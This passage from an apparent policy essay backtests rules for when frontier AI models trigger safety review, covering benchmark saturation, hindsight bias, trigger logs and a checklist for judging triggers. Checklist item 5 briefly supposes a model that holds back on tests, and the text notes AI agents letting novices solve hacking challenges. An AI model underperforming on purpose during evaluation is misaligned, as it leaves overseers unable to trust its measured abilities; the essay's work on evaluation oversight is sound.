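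The margin rule did best, firing about every five months between September 2024 and April 2026. Its February firing would also have covered Opus 4.6, which came out the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and scored 155.6. Anthropic would therefore have been under review two months before Mythos Preview.

The break-in-trend rule fired twice on gains of about one point, well within the uncertainty of the scores. Progress had been so slow in the year after GPT-4 that any small gain looked like an acceleration. The record later rose by almost 25 points without triggering the rule, because the pace was fairly steady. A break in trend is a reason to look for a cause, but steady progress can also reach a dangerous level without any break in trend.

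A more cautious margin rule, suggested earlier for composite indexes, uses the top of each model's 90% interval instead of its central score. It would have fired on 14 of the 15 models released after GPT-4, so using it would be almost the same as reviewing every model that sets a record.

The available cyber scores show the same pattern. Opus 4.5 scored 82% on Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, in November 2025. In hugobowne's notes on a later Anthropic system card, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both score 100%. If a 90% threshold had been set when Opus 4.5 came out, Opus 4.6 would have crossed it ten weeks later, and the test could not have distinguished Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview. The same notes list 89% for Opus 4.5, so whether it crossed an 85% threshold would have depended on the test run.

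On its cyber index, Epoch AI puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. That figure would have triggered the break-in-trend rule, but Epoch AI published it nine weeks after Anthropic's partners got access. Many of the older tests were close to saturation, and the gap became clear only with newer benchmarks. Some testers had also used an early version of the model, which was about as strong as GPT-5.5.

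### What hindsight does to the test

Knowing the scores in advance makes all these rules look better than they would have been. With a margin of eight points instead of five, the second rule would have fired three times and missed GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.1 points. Requiring a minimum gain of three points would have removed both false alarms from the third rule, but that number is easy to pick after seeing them. A drafter can reduce this bias by choosing the numbers from scores up to a certain date and testing them only on later models.

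The scores are also retrospective. Epoch AI didn't launch the index until 2025, so nobody could have applied any of these rules in 2024, and it has since recalculated past results. In an earlier edition, o1 scored 140.8 instead of 142.7. That would have been a point short of the margin rule's threshold, delaying the second firing by at least three months. Taking both scores from the same edition doesn't solve this, because the recalculation raised o1's score and slightly lowered o1-mini's.

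The choice of events also biases the test, since both are famous cases from a period of fast AI progress. A period with fewer dangerous models would have produced more false alarms. The series also uses public release dates, although companies have their models earlier. A rule that seems to give 61 days' warning might have given more if applied during development, or less if another company had already finished a stronger model.

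### Keeping a trigger log

A log of real decisions avoids most of these problems because someone writes each entry before the outcome is known. For each test, the log should record the date, the exact version of the model and the measure, the score, the threshold, the decision and the reasons. Twelve months later, an outside reviewer adds a verdict on whether the model had the ability, or notes that the question is still unresolved.

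The log should also include near-firings. If a near-firing is a score within one point of the threshold, the margin rule had three among the models in the table: Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed by 0.8 points in June 2024, o3 by 0.6 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro by 0.3 in December 2025. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* notes that, on the simulated networks, Opus 4.6 had come very close to completing the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview was the first to finish. A reader of the log would have known that a firing was near and wouldn't require a large jump in ability.

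The verdict should come from evidence that wasn't used to make the decision. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes trials in which novices and technical users struggled with the harder hacking challenges, even with eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025. With later AI agents, people without any cyber expertise could solve them all. A log entry from August 2025 about help for novices might therefore get the verdict "absent" for chatbots, with a note that the ability appeared later with agents.

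When some cases are unresolved, the false-alarm rate can only be given as a range. Of the four trigger firings at Anthropic and OpenAI described earlier, two remain unresolved and later evidence supported the other two, so between zero and half were false alarms. Even with every case resolved, 3 false alarms in 10 firings would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Companies that use the same trigger should pool their logs, because it would take many years to learn much from separate ones.

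The institute could also give a full review to one in five of the models that didn't set off the trigger, chosen at random. Each review would probably find nothing, but without them the institute can't tell from its log how often the trigger misses dangerous models. If the first ten reviews found no dangerous model, the true share among models that didn't set off the trigger could still be as high as 26%. After 30 clean reviews, that upper limit would fall to about 10%.

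### A checklist for judging someone else's trigger

A weak answer to question 1, 9 or 11 is especially serious, because better tests won't fix it.

1. Does the text describe the event separately from the score, and would two assessors agree on whether it has happened?
2. Do today's leading models already meet it? If so, what will the trigger reveal about the next one?
3. Could a dangerous model escape the wording, for example because a rival's model can do the same thing?
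4. What is the highest score a perfect model could get on the measure, and how close are the three best models to it?
5. If there are two measures, would a leak, a weak test set-up or a model that holds back affect both?
6. Does the rule fix the testing budget, require tests without safeguards and cover the version that the company will release?
7. Is the threshold a fixed number or a margin? If it is a margin, can a company stay below it by improving in small steps?
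8. Does it leave enough time for the longest gap between tests plus the time needed to install safeguards?
9. Who decides that the trigger has fired, what does that person lose by saying yes, and what happens if nobody decides?
10. Is the response mild enough for the number of false alarms to expect, and what evidence would end it?
11. When does the measure lapse, what applies until there is a new one, and who pays for the gap?
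12. On which dates would the rule have fired over the past two years, and did the drafter choose the numbers before looking?
13. Can outsiders read a log of firings, near-firings and later verdicts, and does anyone check the models that passed?
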